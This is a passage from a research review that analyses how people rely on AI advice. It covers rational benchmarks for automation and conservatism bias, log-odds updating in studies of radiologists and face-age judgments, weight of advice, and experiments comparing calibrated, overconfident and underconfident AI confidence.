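3. The difference of 30 is the most that combining the two sources could add.
4. The rational decision-maker follows the AI in 70 of the 120 disagreements, or 58%. The doctor followed it in 29%, so she relied on it too little.
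5. A rational decision-maker who could switch only 35 times, like the doctor, would use all 35 switches on blurred images. She would be right on about 25 of them, on 10 of the other 35 blurred images and on 40 sharp ones, for a total of 155.

The doctor's shortfall then divides into two parts:

reliance loss = (170 − 155) ÷ 30 = 0.50

discrimination loss = (155 − 135) ÷ 30 = 0.67

Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases. Here they add up to more than 1 because the doctor performed below the baseline, and would have done better by ignoring the AI.

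The rational decision-maker also gives up 20 right answers, all on blurred images. Her RSR is 0.67, the same as the doctor's, and her automation bias is also the same by Campagner and colleagues' odds ratio. She does better than the doctor because she corrects 50 wrong answers instead of 15. Giving up a third of one's right answers after AI advice can be rational, so a count of harmful revisions is not enough to determine whether someone revised rationally.

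Guo and colleagues express both losses in points rather than as distances from the ideal switching rate. If the doctor and the AI were equally likely to be right on every scan, she would score the same whether she always switched or never did. Her switching rate could then be far from whatever rate was called ideal, and she would still lose no points.

### What the reanalysis found

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan (2019), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. The AI was so much more accurate than the participants that even the rational decision-maker gained little from seeing their answers alongside the AI's. Almost every group scored below the baseline and would have done better by always accepting the AI's answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether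 people and AI can do better together. They also found that telling people the AI's accuracy led to less discrimination loss than showing them a heatmap of the words behind its answer, while reliance loss was about the same.

In the second experiment, Bansal and colleagues (2021) made the AI about as accurate as the participants. People answered questions from the American law school admission test, with or without explanations of the AI's advice. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations brought no significant further gain. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people followed the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would have, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the shortfall was discrimination loss. A general warning to trust the AI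 less would therefore have barely helped, but a clue about which answers to doubt might have helped a lot.

Fogliato and colleagues (2021) had people predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction along with the question, and others answered alone first. The two groups scored similarly, but in the reanalysis those who had answered alone first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss.

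The benchmark behind these results can count unavoidable bad luck as discrimination loss. Counting outcomes originally drew the same objection. The best choice for a hotel review depends on how often the AI is right about reviews like it, and no two reviews are the same. Guo and colleagues get around this in their main figures by letting the rational decision-maker treat the recorded outcomes as known. When the case itself identifies the outcome, this decision-maker chooses with hindsight that participants did not have. They also calculated a more cautious benchmark by grouping similar cases, and report that it confirmed their conclusions.

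The framework also does not separate two possible causes of discrimination loss: misjudging when the AI is likely to be wrong, and misjudging when one's own answer is likely to be wrong. It allows only a choice between the person's answer and the AI's, so it is a poor fit for numerical estimates, where people often settle somewhere in between.

### Updating in log odds

When people state probabilities, researchers can apply Edwards's odds rule to AI advice. Taking logarithms turns its multiplication into addition, and a version associated with the economist David Grether attaches a weight to each part:

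log(new odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's advice) + d × log(old odds)

Someone who follows Bayes's theorem has b = 1 and d = 1. If d is 1 and b is less than 1, the person moves in the right direction but not far enough, which is conservatism in Edwards's sense. If b is greater than 1, they overreact to the AI.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. A person is 60% sure of A, and an AI that has looked at separate evidence is 80% sure of B. The person's odds on B are 40 to 60, or 2/3. If the AI is well calibrated and started from even odds, its advice multiplies the odds on B by 80/20, or 4. If the person gives the advice full weight, the new odds are 4 × 2/3, or about 2.67 to 1, and the probability of B is 73%. At half weight, the multiplier is the square root of 4, or 2, and the probability is 57%. At quarter weight, the multiplier is the fourth root of 4, or about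 1.41, and the probability is 49%.

If both kinds of error are equally bad, the person should switch when the probability of B ends up above 50%. She therefore switches at full weight and at half weight but not at quarter weight, because the tipping point is a weight of about 0.29. A researcher who counts switches would see no difference between a person who uses all of the AI's evidence and one who uses half of it.

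The amount of under-updating a switch count can detect depends on how sure people were at the start. The table gives the final probability of B for three starting points.

| Weight on the AI's evidence | 60% sure of A | 75% sure of A | 85% sure of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 73% | 57% | 41% |
| Half | 57% | 40% | 26% |
| Quarter | 49% | 32% | 20% |

A person who is 75% confident in A and gives the advice half the weight it deserves will keep A, even though the evidence justified switching. At 85% confidence, even a perfect Bayesian keeps A. If the AI is right in that case, the trial counts as conservatism bias on the outcome measure, although the person gave the advice the weight it deserved. Counting switches therefore misses some conservatism and also records it in some trials where people weighted the advice correctly.

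### Radiologists and overlapping evidence

The example assumes that the AI has separate evidence, but in practice it often doesn't. A radiologist and an AI usually look at the same X-ray. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists.

The radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients of Stanford's healthcare system. For each possible condition, they gave a probability on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. In different parts of the experiment, they also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's probabilities, both or neither. Five chest specialists at another hospital supplied the correct answers. A condition counted as present if their average probability was above 50%, so "accuracy" here means agreement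 with these specialists.

To estimate the weights, Agarwal and colleagues needed the same radiologist's opinion of the same patient with and without the AI. One group of 33 radiologists judged 60 patients under all four conditions, waiting at least two weeks before seeing the same patient again so that they would forget the earlier encounter. Another 35 judged 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

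The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to those predictions but did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain.

Conservatism alone can't explain this harm. A person who gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction, and changes a decision only when a Bayesian would also have changed it. They gain less from the advice than they could, but it should not make their decisions worse on average. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the radiologists' decisions got worse because they failed to allow for overlapping evidence.

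The same revision can be too small or too large, depending on how much the person's evidence overlaps with the AI's. Suppose a radiologist and an AI both start from even odds and each estimate that a condition is 80% likely. If their evidence is independent, the combined odds are 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, and she should now be 94% sure. If the AI has only detected the same shadow that she noticed, its advice adds no information and she should stay at 80%. If she moves to 89%, she is conservative in the first case, because she has given the AI's advice half weight, but has moved nine points too far in the second.

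Agarwal and colleagues fitted several versions of the log-odds equation. The version that fitted best, by a wide margin, described radiologists who treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. In a version that allowed fully for the overlap between the two, b was 0.53 and d was 1.02. Agarwal and colleagues call it "automation neglect" when b is smaller than d, as it is in both versions, and "automation bias" when b is larger. Only the best-fitting version reproduced the finding that radiologists raised their own estimates on average when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, while a Bayesian would have lowered them.

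The radiologists were right to discount the AI somewhat, because it was partly repeating what they had already seen. So although 0.26 is close to the quarter weight in the table above, it doesn't mean that they used only a quarter of what they should have. The 0.53 is nearer to a pure measure of conservatism, since it is the weight on what the AI added, but it comes from a version that fits the data much less well. It seems safe to say that the radiologists under-reacted to the AI overall, and that in some cases they moved the wrong way. Counting how often they switched answers would not have separated these two problems, which matter for what a hospital should do. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's predictions.

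### When one weight is not enough

A single value of b can also be misleading because it is an average. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces each. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the way the AI arrives at its advice.) Participants estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI's verdict of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their estimate. The AI was right 76% of the time. Participants' estimates were on the correct side of 50% in 62% of cases before the advice and 66% after it. They left their estimates unchanged 79% of the time.

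Fitted to all 60,252 pairs of estimates, the log-odds equation gives b = 0.51 and d = 0.78. This looks like fairly ordinary conservatism, but the 0.51 combines overreaction when the AI contradicted a firm opinion with under-reaction when people were unsure. The AI said "Over 21" for about 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not, so this verdict should multiply the odds by 2.75 if its evidence is independent of the participant's. After that verdict, anyone who started at 10% or below should have finished no higher than about 23%, but these participants finished at 32% on average. Those who started between 40% and 50% should have moved up by about 24 points, but they moved up by 8.

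Kovach and colleagues found that two other rules predicted the revisions better. In one, people move a fixed part of the way towards a belief that they associate with the verdict. In the other, they keep their estimate if it already agrees with the verdict, and otherwise move part of the way towards 50%. The overreaction may also be less irrational than it appears, because the calculation assumes that people's first estimates reflect how sure they are. A participant who glances at a face and puts the slider at 2% probably isn't 98% sure, and they may remember this when they see a contrary verdict.

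### Weight of advice

For numerical questions, psychologists had a simpler measure long before they studied AI advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If you guess that two cities are 400 km apart, see advice of 600 km and change your guess to 470 km, your weight of advice is 70/200, or 0.35. A weight of 0 means you ignored the advice, and 1 means you adopted it completely.

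*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the experimenters' description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. This description was the only factor that independently predicted the overall weight people gave to advice.

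Researchers often treat 50% as the rational weight and anything lower as "egocentric discounting", an excessive attachment to one's own opinion. But 50% is only right if the advice is exactly as reliable as one's own estimate, as the thesis chapter *Context of advice* points out. It mentions an experiment in which the advice came from a random number generator, so that any weight above zero was too much. When both estimates are unbiased and their errors are unrelated, the best weight is:

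best weight = own error variance ÷ (own error variance + adviser's error variance)

If the adviser's errors are typically half the size of yours, your error variance is four times as large and the best weight to give the advice is 0.8. Moving 48% of the way towards such an expert would fall further short of the best weight than moving 37% of the way towards an equal. The meta-analysis shows that people respond to an adviser's apparent quality, but we can't tell from these averages whether they respond enough.

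An average weight of 37% on advice can mean that everyone moves about a third of the way toward it, or that about a third of people adopt it and the rest ignore it. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis that Helmer, Ventura and colleagues presented in 2026, uses a "dual hurdle" model that treats ignoring advice, adopting it and compromising as separate strategies. This distinction matters for AI advice because people who ignore the AI entirely probably need different help from people who give it slightly too little weight.

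### Neglecting the base rate

So far, over-reliance has meant giving the AI's evidence too much weight. It could also come from giving everything else too little. In a 2025 workshop paper, *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues propose that over-reliance is a form of base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something was before the new evidence arrived. They write Bayes's theorem in terms familiar to machine-learning engineers:

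probability that the AI's alert is right = (recall × base rate) ÷ [recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

Recall is the share of real cases that the AI flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other cases that it flags. Suppose 20 patients in 1,000 have a fracture, and an AI flags 80% of patients with a fracture and 10% of those without. It will flag 16 patients with a fracture and 98 without one, so an alert is right only 14% of the time. A doctor who ignores the base rate and starts from even odds will think the alert is 89% likely to be right. A doctor who mistakes the recall for the chance that the alert is right will say 80%. Both would rely on the alert far too much, even though they understand how good the AI is at spotting fractures.

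In the log-odds equation, this error is a value of d below 1. The estimates of 0.88 for radiologists and 0.78 for people judging faces suggest that the error exists but is mild. They don't test it directly, because the old odds in both studies were the person's own reading of the case. People may hold on to an opinion they have just formed and still ignore a statistic about fractures in general. Mikhaylova and colleagues have designed an interface that asks for the person's probability, then shows the AI's answer and reliability, and then calculates what the combined probability should be, but they offer no experimental results of their own.

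Unlike counting outcomes, this approach works without a known correct answer. When a manager uses an AI to choose whom to hire, nobody may know for years whether the choice was good, and nobody will ever know how the rejected candidates would have done. Researchers can still check whether the manager's final judgment follows from the evidence she had.

### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), writing as philosophers in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, also argue that a wrong answer isn't what makes a decision biased. They say a person shows automation bias only if evidence against the automated cue was available to them. A pilot who obeys a faulty navigation instruction may be biased if the instruments plainly contradict it, but is merely unlucky if nothing does. Their definition also excludes errors by people whose workload made checking impossible.

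Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people follow the system without looking at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which people know about the contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. They consider the weak form a kind of negligence. They are more troubled by the strong form, in which people defer to the machine as an authority and stop exercising their own judgment.

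The distinction is difficult to apply to human-first experiments. Participants have at least looked at the evidence before they see any advice, but often their only reason to doubt the AI's answer is their own first answer. A participant who properly solves a logic puzzle and then gives up the solution shows something like strong automation bias, while one who guessed correctly and then switches had hardly any evidence to disregard. Both fall under pattern 4 in the table of reliance patterns, and only their certainty ratings give even weak evidence of who solved the puzzle and who guessed.

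Strong automation bias also needs a rational benchmark, perhaps more than Jovchevski and colleagues allow. Following an AI against contrary evidence is sometimes correct, as it was for the person who was 60% sure of A and was advised by an AI that was 80% sure of B. Jovchevski and colleagues call the deference they object to unwarranted, but judging that requires some idea of how reliable the system and the contrary evidence are.

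### What the benchmark requires

Researchers who count outcomes have good reason to reply that most experiments don't record enough to determine what the evidence justified. A rational benchmark requires probabilities and a measure of how bad each kind of mistake is.

In the logic-puzzle experiment, for example, neither the participants' certainty ratings nor the AI's confidence phrases translate directly into probabilities. Suppose a participant's rating means she is 60% sure of one of two answers, and the AI is "moderately confident" of the other. She should switch if that phrase means 75%, but not if it means 55%. The researcher has to choose a number for the phrase, and whether the participant's answer counts as biased depends on that choice.

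The harm a doctor assigns to each kind of error matters just as much. A doctor who considers a missed fracture three times as bad as a false alarm should act on any probability above 25%. She could therefore be right to keep a diagnosis of "fracture" even after an AI has persuaded her that there probably isn't one. An observer who recorded only her answers would think she had ignored good advice. Agarwal and colleagues collected both probabilities and treatment recommendations, partly to estimate how each radiologist weighed the two errors.

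Even good records may not show what a rational person would have done. Kovach and colleagues accept that there is no single Bayesian answer when people don't know how the AI produces its advice, because the answer depends on what they assume about the AI. They told half of their participants how often the AI was right for each age group, which made little difference to how people revised. That information was still incomplete, because the correct calculation requires the AI's accuracy on faces similar to the one being judged. If researchers allow people any assumptions, almost any revision can be called rational.

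Guo and colleagues avoid this by giving their rational decision-maker the true statistics of the experiment. That makes the benchmark definite, but it no longer reflects what the participant knew. A participant can fall short of it by reasoning badly or by never having received the relevant facts, and only bad reasoning is a bias in the sense that critics of outcome counting meant.

Better records are not hard to collect. Kovach and colleagues' participants typically took about four seconds to give a first probability, and about 40 minutes to complete the whole session of 160 faces. For finished experiments, accuracy alone is sometimes enough to calculate a rough benchmark. In the logic puzzles, the pilot group was right 26% of the time and the AI 50%. If their errors were unrelated, the AI was right in about 74% of the disagreements where one of them was right. A participant who knew these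 figures and had no other clue should have taken the AI's answer every time, which would have given them an RSR of zero.

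## The case that calibrated AI confidence reduces both biases

Always taking the AI's answer was the best policy for the puzzle-solvers only if they couldn't tell its good answers from its bad ones. An AI that states its confidence might give people a way to tell them apart.

Suppose a doctor is 75% sure that a scan shows a fracture, and an AI with separate evidence gives the opposite answer. If both started from even odds and both kinds of error are equally bad, she should switch when the AI's answer is more than 75% likely to be right on its own evidence. A calibrated AI's stated confidence gives her that likelihood, so she should switch if it is 90% and keep her answer if it is 60%.

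Now suppose the AI is overconfident, and only 70% of its "90%" answers are right. She switches when she should have kept her answer, which is automation bias. If the AI is underconfident, and 85% of its "60%" answers are right, she keeps an answer she should have given up, which is conservatism bias. A calibrated AI should cause neither bias. This assumes that she takes the AI's number at face value and has a fair idea of how reliable her own answer is.

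Fregosi and colleagues point out that earlier researchers usually assumed the AI was well calibrated. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, for example, found in 2020 that people were more likely to follow advice with a stated confidence above 80% and more sceptical of advice below 60%. This is sensible if the stated confidence is accurate. But people tend to treat confidence as a sign of accuracy when they can't check accuracy directly, so they may respond the same way when the stated confidence is wrong.

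### The results with logic puzzles

Fregosi and colleagues tested this by comparing two groups of their logic puzzles. Eight puzzles had advice that they called calibrated (right with high confidence, or wrong with low confidence), and seven had miscalibrated advice (wrong with high confidence, or right with low confidence).

Accuracy rose between the initial and final decisions by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones (0 to 4). The table gives the other results, first by calibration and then by confidence level. The two biases are measured as odds ratios, so lower is better.

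| | Calibrated | Miscalibrated | High confidence | Moderate confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 | 0.53 | 1.44 | 5.96 |
| Appropriate reliance level | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Usefulness rating (1 to 4) | 2.21 | 2.09 | 2.48 | 2.24 | 1.87 |

Fregosi and colleagues conclude that miscalibrated AI confidence makes both biases worse. They argue that high confidence helps people overcome conservatism, but that only calibrated confidence reduces both biases. Moderate confidence also improved accuracy somewhat, which they take to mean that an ambiguous signal is better than a strong but misleading one.

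Fregosi and colleagues also think that participants sensed the miscalibration, although nobody had told them. Participants rated calibrated advice as slightly more useful, and the researchers suggest that people may have dismissed some advice because they noticed that its confidence didn't match its correctness. The researchers recommend that developers calibrate their systems and tell users how well calibrated they are. They warn that unwarranted confidence in medical systems could lead doctors to follow an AI without much thought, and so shift responsibility away from the people who are supposed to decide.

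### Calibration or confidence?

Several columns of the table are almost the same. The miscalibrated puzzles and the high-confidence puzzles have the same automation bias, 0.46. The miscalibrated puzzles and the low-confidence puzzles have nearly the same conservatism bias, 6.29 and 5.96. This follows from how the study defines calibration:

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | calibrated | miscalibrated |
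| AI wrong | miscalibrated | calibrated |

Automation bias can occur only when the AI is wrong. If we leave aside moderate confidence, wrong advice is "miscalibrated" when the AI's confidence is high and "calibrated" when it is low. The two figures of 0.46 therefore describe the same decisions, and so do the two figures of 0.14.

Conservatism bias can occur only when the AI is right, and in those cases the labels swap, so correct advice is "miscalibrated" when it comes with low confidence. So 6.29 and 5.96 describe the same decisions, as do 0.54 and 0.53. The figures in each pair differ slightly because this odds ratio also counts decisions where the bias could not have occurred, and the columns contain different numbers of those.

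People followed confident advice more than hesitant advice, whether it was right or wrong, so the finding about calibration is the same as the finding about confidence.

A hypothetical participant who pays attention only to the confidence phrase follows 60% of confident advice and 15% of hesitant advice. On the calibrated puzzles, he therefore follows 60% of the right advice and 15% of the wrong advice. On the miscalibrated puzzles, these rates are reversed. Both of his biases are much worse on the miscalibrated puzzles, even though he uses the same rule throughout and notices nothing about the AI's calibration.

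Even a well-calibrated AI gives some wrong answers with high confidence, and those answers would count as miscalibrated in this study. Fregosi and colleagues recommend that future studies use "probabilistic calibration", which presumably means comparing whole systems whose confidence matches their accuracy over many answers with systems whose confidence does not.

The experiment does support a more limited claim, that people respond strongly to an AI's stated confidence, even when it is only a short phrase, and would make better decisions if high confidence usually came with right answers and low confidence with wrong ones. An AI whose confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones in this way has metacognitive sensitivity. The calibrated puzzles show roughly what people could do with an AI that had a great deal of it.

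### How often each label was right

Whether the participants were wise to follow the labels depends on how often the AI was right at each level of confidence. Fregosi and colleagues publish only the totals, but we can infer the counts that follow from their averages with some confidence.

The first step is to find out how many puzzles had each label. Fifteen puzzles had either high or low confidence, and the same fifteen were either calibrated or miscalibrated. Their usefulness ratings must therefore add up to the same total whichever way we group them:

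by calibration: (8 × 2.21) + (7 × 2.09) = 32.31

by confidence, with 7 high and 8 low: (7 × 2.48) + (8 × 1.87) = 32.32

The second total would be 32.93 with eight high-confidence puzzles and seven low-confidence ones, or 31.71 with six and nine. So there were almost certainly seven high-confidence puzzles and eight low-confidence ones.

The AI must have been right equally often with high and with low confidence. The seven high-confidence puzzles and the seven miscalibrated puzzles include the same high-confidence wrong answers. The rest of the first group are right answers given with high confidence, and the rest of the second are right answers given with low confidence, so there are equally many of each.

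That size was probably four puzzles. It has to be three, four or five, because the AI was right on ten puzzles and only five had moderate confidence. The width of the published confidence intervals depends on the number of decisions. When the AI's confidence was low, the width implies about 545 decisions in which someone had a wrong first answer and saw correct advice. Four puzzles, each seen by 184 people, would make 736 decisions, so 26% of first answers would have been right, the same share as in the pilot. The share would be about 1% with three puzzles and about 41% with five.

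The same intervals and odds ratios give a rough idea of how people responded to each label:

| AI's confidence | Puzzles | AI right | Wrong answers corrected after right advice | Right answers given up after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7 | 4 (57%) | about 62% | about 33% |
| Moderate | 5 | 2 (40%) | about 42% | about 9% |
| Low | 8 | 4 (50%) | about 18% | about 13% |

As a check, the high and low rows imply accuracy gains of about 21 points on the calibrated puzzles and 2 to 3 points on the miscalibrated ones. The published gains are 20 and 2 points.

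If these counts are right, participants could learn very little from the confidence labels. The AI was right on 57% of the puzzles when it was highly confident, 50% when it was slightly confident, and even fewer when it was moderately confident. It was also much more accurate than the participants at every confidence level.

The labels therefore gave participants no good reason to reject any of the AI's answers. Always accepting them would have given 50% accuracy, about twice what people in the pilot achieved alone. Participants who had the AI's help probably achieved a little over 40%.

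When the AI's advice was right, participants corrected 62% of their wrong answers if it came with high confidence and only 18% if it came with low confidence. They left many errors uncorrected in the low-confidence case, but this was understandable, because a person who hears that a system is only "slightly confident" has good reason to discount its answer.

The verbal labels make calibration even harder to define here. Fregosi and colleagues used phrases instead of percentages because people interpret the same percentage differently, and they note that 75% confidence has counted as high in one study and medium in another. But a phrase doesn't correspond to a definite accuracy. "Highly confident" was an overstatement on nearly any reading, since the AI was right only slightly more than half the time. "Slightly confident" may have been fair for an AI that was right half the time when choosing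 among five options, although the researchers count every right answer with that label as miscalibrated.

### How much harm each bias did

Automation bias more than tripled, from 0.14 when the AI's wrong advice was hesitant to 0.46 when it was confident. At the higher level, people lost about a third of their right answers, which is a real harm. But automation bias stayed below 1 even when the AI was highly confident, which means people kept more of their right answers than they gave up.

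Participants also had few right answers to lose. On the three puzzles with confident wrong advice, they gave up about 0.4 right answers on average. On the four with hesitant right advice, they kept about 2.4 wrong answers, compared with 1.1 on the four with confident right advice. These missed corrections account for about four fifths of the gap in improvement between the calibrated and miscalibrated puzzles, so the benefit that Fregosi and colleagues found was mostly a reduction in conservatism.

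We can use the same rates to estimate the effect of other labels. Suppose the AI is still right on ten of 20 puzzles. It is confident about ten answers, of which eight are right, and hesitant about the other ten, of which two are right. If people respond to each label as they did in the experiment, their accuracy rises by about 17 points. If the AI is instead highly confident about all 20 answers, it is badly overconfident, since only half are right, but accuracy rises by about 18 points.

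The overconfident AI does so well because the participants were so weak at these puzzles that nearly anything that made them follow the AI more would have helped them. But they might soon stop believing an AI that was confident about everything. *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes experiments in which the university's researchers deliberately exaggerated an AI's confidence. Fregosi and colleagues object that in high-stakes or demanding work, such exaggeration could make both biases worse.

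The estimate would be very different for people who were as good as the AI. They would start with more right answers, so each time they followed confident wrong advice, it would reduce their accuracy more on average. Whether stated confidence raises or lowers accuracy, and by how much, therefore depends on how good people are at the task, which is one reason not to assume these results apply to doctors.

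### Did participants sense the miscalibration?

The evidence that participants noticed the miscalibration is weak. They could notice that an answer's confidence didn't match its correctness only if they knew something about whether the answer was correct. Some did because they had solved the puzzle, but people who have solved a puzzle can reject a wrong answer without forming any view of the AI's calibration.

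The usefulness ratings differ by only 0.12 on a four-point scale, partly because the mix of confidence labels differed. Half of the calibrated puzzles had high-confidence labels, compared with three of the seven miscalibrated ones, and people rated confident advice as much more useful. If the label alone determined the rating, the averages would be about 2.18 and 2.13, a gap that accounts for roughly a third of the difference. The rest is consistent with some participants recognising good or bad answers.

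Fregosi and colleagues also suggest that the appropriate reliance level was high at high confidence because people understand an AI's "mental state" better when it expresses itself clearly, and can then judge more easily whether to believe it. A simpler explanation is that participants had many wrong answers and followed confident advice more often. The appropriate reliance level rises when people correct wrong answers after right advice, so it could rise without any improvement in their judgment.

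Participants seemed somewhat able to tell right advice from wrong. They followed confident right advice about 62% of the time and confident wrong advice about 33% of the time, so they weren't just obeying the confidence label. At low confidence, the gap was only about 5 percentage points. Perhaps a strong claim makes people look harder at the answer, which would fit Fregosi and colleagues' explanation. Or perhaps people paid less attention to low-confidence advice and so missed the cases where it was right.

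The puzzles could also have caused much of this. Confident wrong advice appeared on only three puzzles, the same three for everyone, so one puzzle with an unusually tempting wrong answer could have moved the figure a good deal. The published confidence intervals don't account for this, because they describe how the results might vary with other people, not with other puzzles. People gave up fewer right answers when wrong advice came with moderate confidence than when it came with low confidence. This is the opposite of the expected effect, and it gives some reason to worry that the choice of puzzles affected the results.

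Randomly assigning the confidence labels would deal with most of these problems. Half of the participants could see a wrong answer to a puzzle labeled high confidence, and the other half could see the same answer labeled low confidence, so the difference between the groups would be due to the label. Finding an effect of calibration, rather than of confidence, would still require a different design.

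### An experiment that varied calibration between groups

That design gives different people AIs that are equally accurate but differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. In an online experiment of this kind, 126 people identified whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People without help got about 65% right.

For each photograph, participants chose a city, saw the AI's answer with a percentage and a coloured bar for its confidence, and then made a final decision. They practised on ten photographs and answered a questionnaire about how much they trusted the AI. The results come from 30 further photographs. Participants never learned whether an answer was correct.

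The experimenters randomly divided the participants into three groups of 42. The AI was right on 70% of the photographs in every group, and the groups differed only in the AI's average stated confidence, which was 60%, 70% or 80%. Confidence in a single answer could be up to 15 points above or below the average. The experimenters called switching to a wrong AI answer "misuse" and failing to switch to a right one "disuse".

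| | Underconfident AI (60%) | Calibrated AI (70%) | Overconfident AI (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 29.6% | 28.2% | 41.3% |
| Disuse | 83.3% | 73.0% | 73.2% |
| Switched to the AI's answer | 40.5% | 57.0% | 69.6% |
| Gain in accuracy | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |

The overconfident AI led to more misuse than the calibrated one, and the underconfident AI led to more disuse. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance. People with the calibrated AI also gained more accuracy than either of the other groups. This is much better evidence for calibration than the logic puzzles provide, because participants could have produced the entire puzzle result just by following the confidence phrase. In this experiment, the calibrated AI had neither the highest confidence nor the lowest, so a general preference for confident advice cannot explain why it did best.

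On these figures, calibration appears to minimise both errors. People with the calibrated AI accepted wrong advice no more often than people with the underconfident AI, and rejected correct advice no more often than people with the overconfident AI. This would be surprising, because people became steadily more willing to switch as the AI's stated confidence rose, and greater willingness usually brings both more good switches and more bad ones. Yet the first ten points of extra confidence seem to have added only good switches, and the next ten only bad ones.

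### Minimising the errors or balancing them

The definitions of misuse and disuse make this result look clearer than it was. The 73% disuse rate includes every photograph on which the AI was right and the person didn't switch, even if the person already had the right answer, so it doesn't show that people rejected nearly three quarters of the good advice they needed.

The published averages confirm this. The AI was right on 21 of the 30 photographs, so 42 people made 882 decisions after correct advice. The figure for the calibrated group, 73.016% before rounding, is 644 out of 882. The figures for the other two groups also correspond to whole numbers of decisions out of 882.

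People who start with 65% of their answers right will keep at least about 65% of their first answers even if they take all the good advice, so the differences between the groups are larger than they look. Assuming people began with 65% accuracy on these 21 photographs, each had an average of about 7.3 wrong answers that the AI could correct. They kept roughly half of those with the underconfident AI and a little under a quarter with either of the others, so underconfidence about doubled their conservatism.

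Misuse has a different weakness as a measure because, with three cities to choose from, it also includes switches from one wrong answer to another, which don't reduce accuracy.

The published figures don't directly show how many right answers people gave up, but we can estimate the net loss by subtracting each person's overall gain in right answers from the number of answers they corrected by switching to right advice. Any difference must come from their other revisions.

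| Per person, over 30 photographs | Underconfident AI | Calibrated AI | Overconfident AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected after right advice | 3.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Net gain in right answers | 2.0 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Net loss from other revisions | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 |

Nearly all of the net loss is probably right answers that people gave up after wrong advice, minus any they found for themselves. By this measure, the underconfident AI did the least damage, followed by the calibrated AI. The difference of about half an answer per person might be due to chance, but it is in the direction that the usual trade-off predicts. Calibration seems to have balanced the two harms best without minimising both.

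The calibrated AI still struck a very good balance. With it, each person corrected about two more errors than with the underconfident AI and lost about 0.5 more right answers to bad advice. With the overconfident AI, people made no more corrections than with the calibrated one and lost another 1.4 right answers each. A hospital that cared only about right answers lost to bad advice might still prefer the underconfident AI, but it would have to accept many more errors that good advice could have prevented.

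In this task, if people started at 65% accuracy, they finished at about 77% when the AI was calibrated and about 72% when it was not. All three groups also did better than the AI's own 70%, whereas the puzzle-solvers would have done better by copying the AI. Overconfidence was therefore harmful with the photographs, where participants had good answers of their own to give up, but might have been harmless with the puzzles.

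### What kind of calibration it was

The experimenters called an AI calibrated if its average confidence equalled its overall accuracy. Calibration normally requires confidence to match accuracy at each confidence level. An AI could report 55% confidence on half of the photographs and 85% on the other half, be right on 70% of each, and still count as calibrated in this experiment, despite an expected calibration error of 15 percentage points.

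The experiment varied the general level of the AI's confidence, not how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. That separation may still have contributed to the result. Suppose most people switch when the stated confidence is above 65%, which is about how often they are right themselves, and the AI's confidence was somewhat higher on the photographs it got right. With an average confidence of 60%, few answers would exceed 65%, so people would reject a lot of good advice. With an average of 70%, the answers above 65% would be mostly right. With an average of 80%, nearly all answers would exceed 65%, including the wrong ones. That would explain why the first increase in confidence mainly helped and the second mainly hurt.

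The groups seem to have trusted the AI about equally before their behavior diverged. After the practice round, average trust in its answers on a seven-point scale was 5.0 in the underconfident group and 5.2 in the other two, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants most likely took each confidence percentage more or less at face value, as the doctor in the opening example does. In a second experiment, telling people that the AI's confidence was miscalibrated did not improve their accuracy.

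The AI was also right 70% of the time in all three groups, so the calibrated AI was always the one with the middle level of confidence. People may have done best with it because its confidence was accurate, or because people with 65% accuracy use advice well when the stated confidence is 70%. Testing an AI with 80% accuracy that stated 70%, 80% or 90% confidence to different groups would help to separate these explanations. If accurate confidence matters most, people should do best at 80%. If they again did best at 70%, the ideal level would depend more on how people respond to confidence than on whether it is accurate.

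## The case for fitting AI confidence to how people respond

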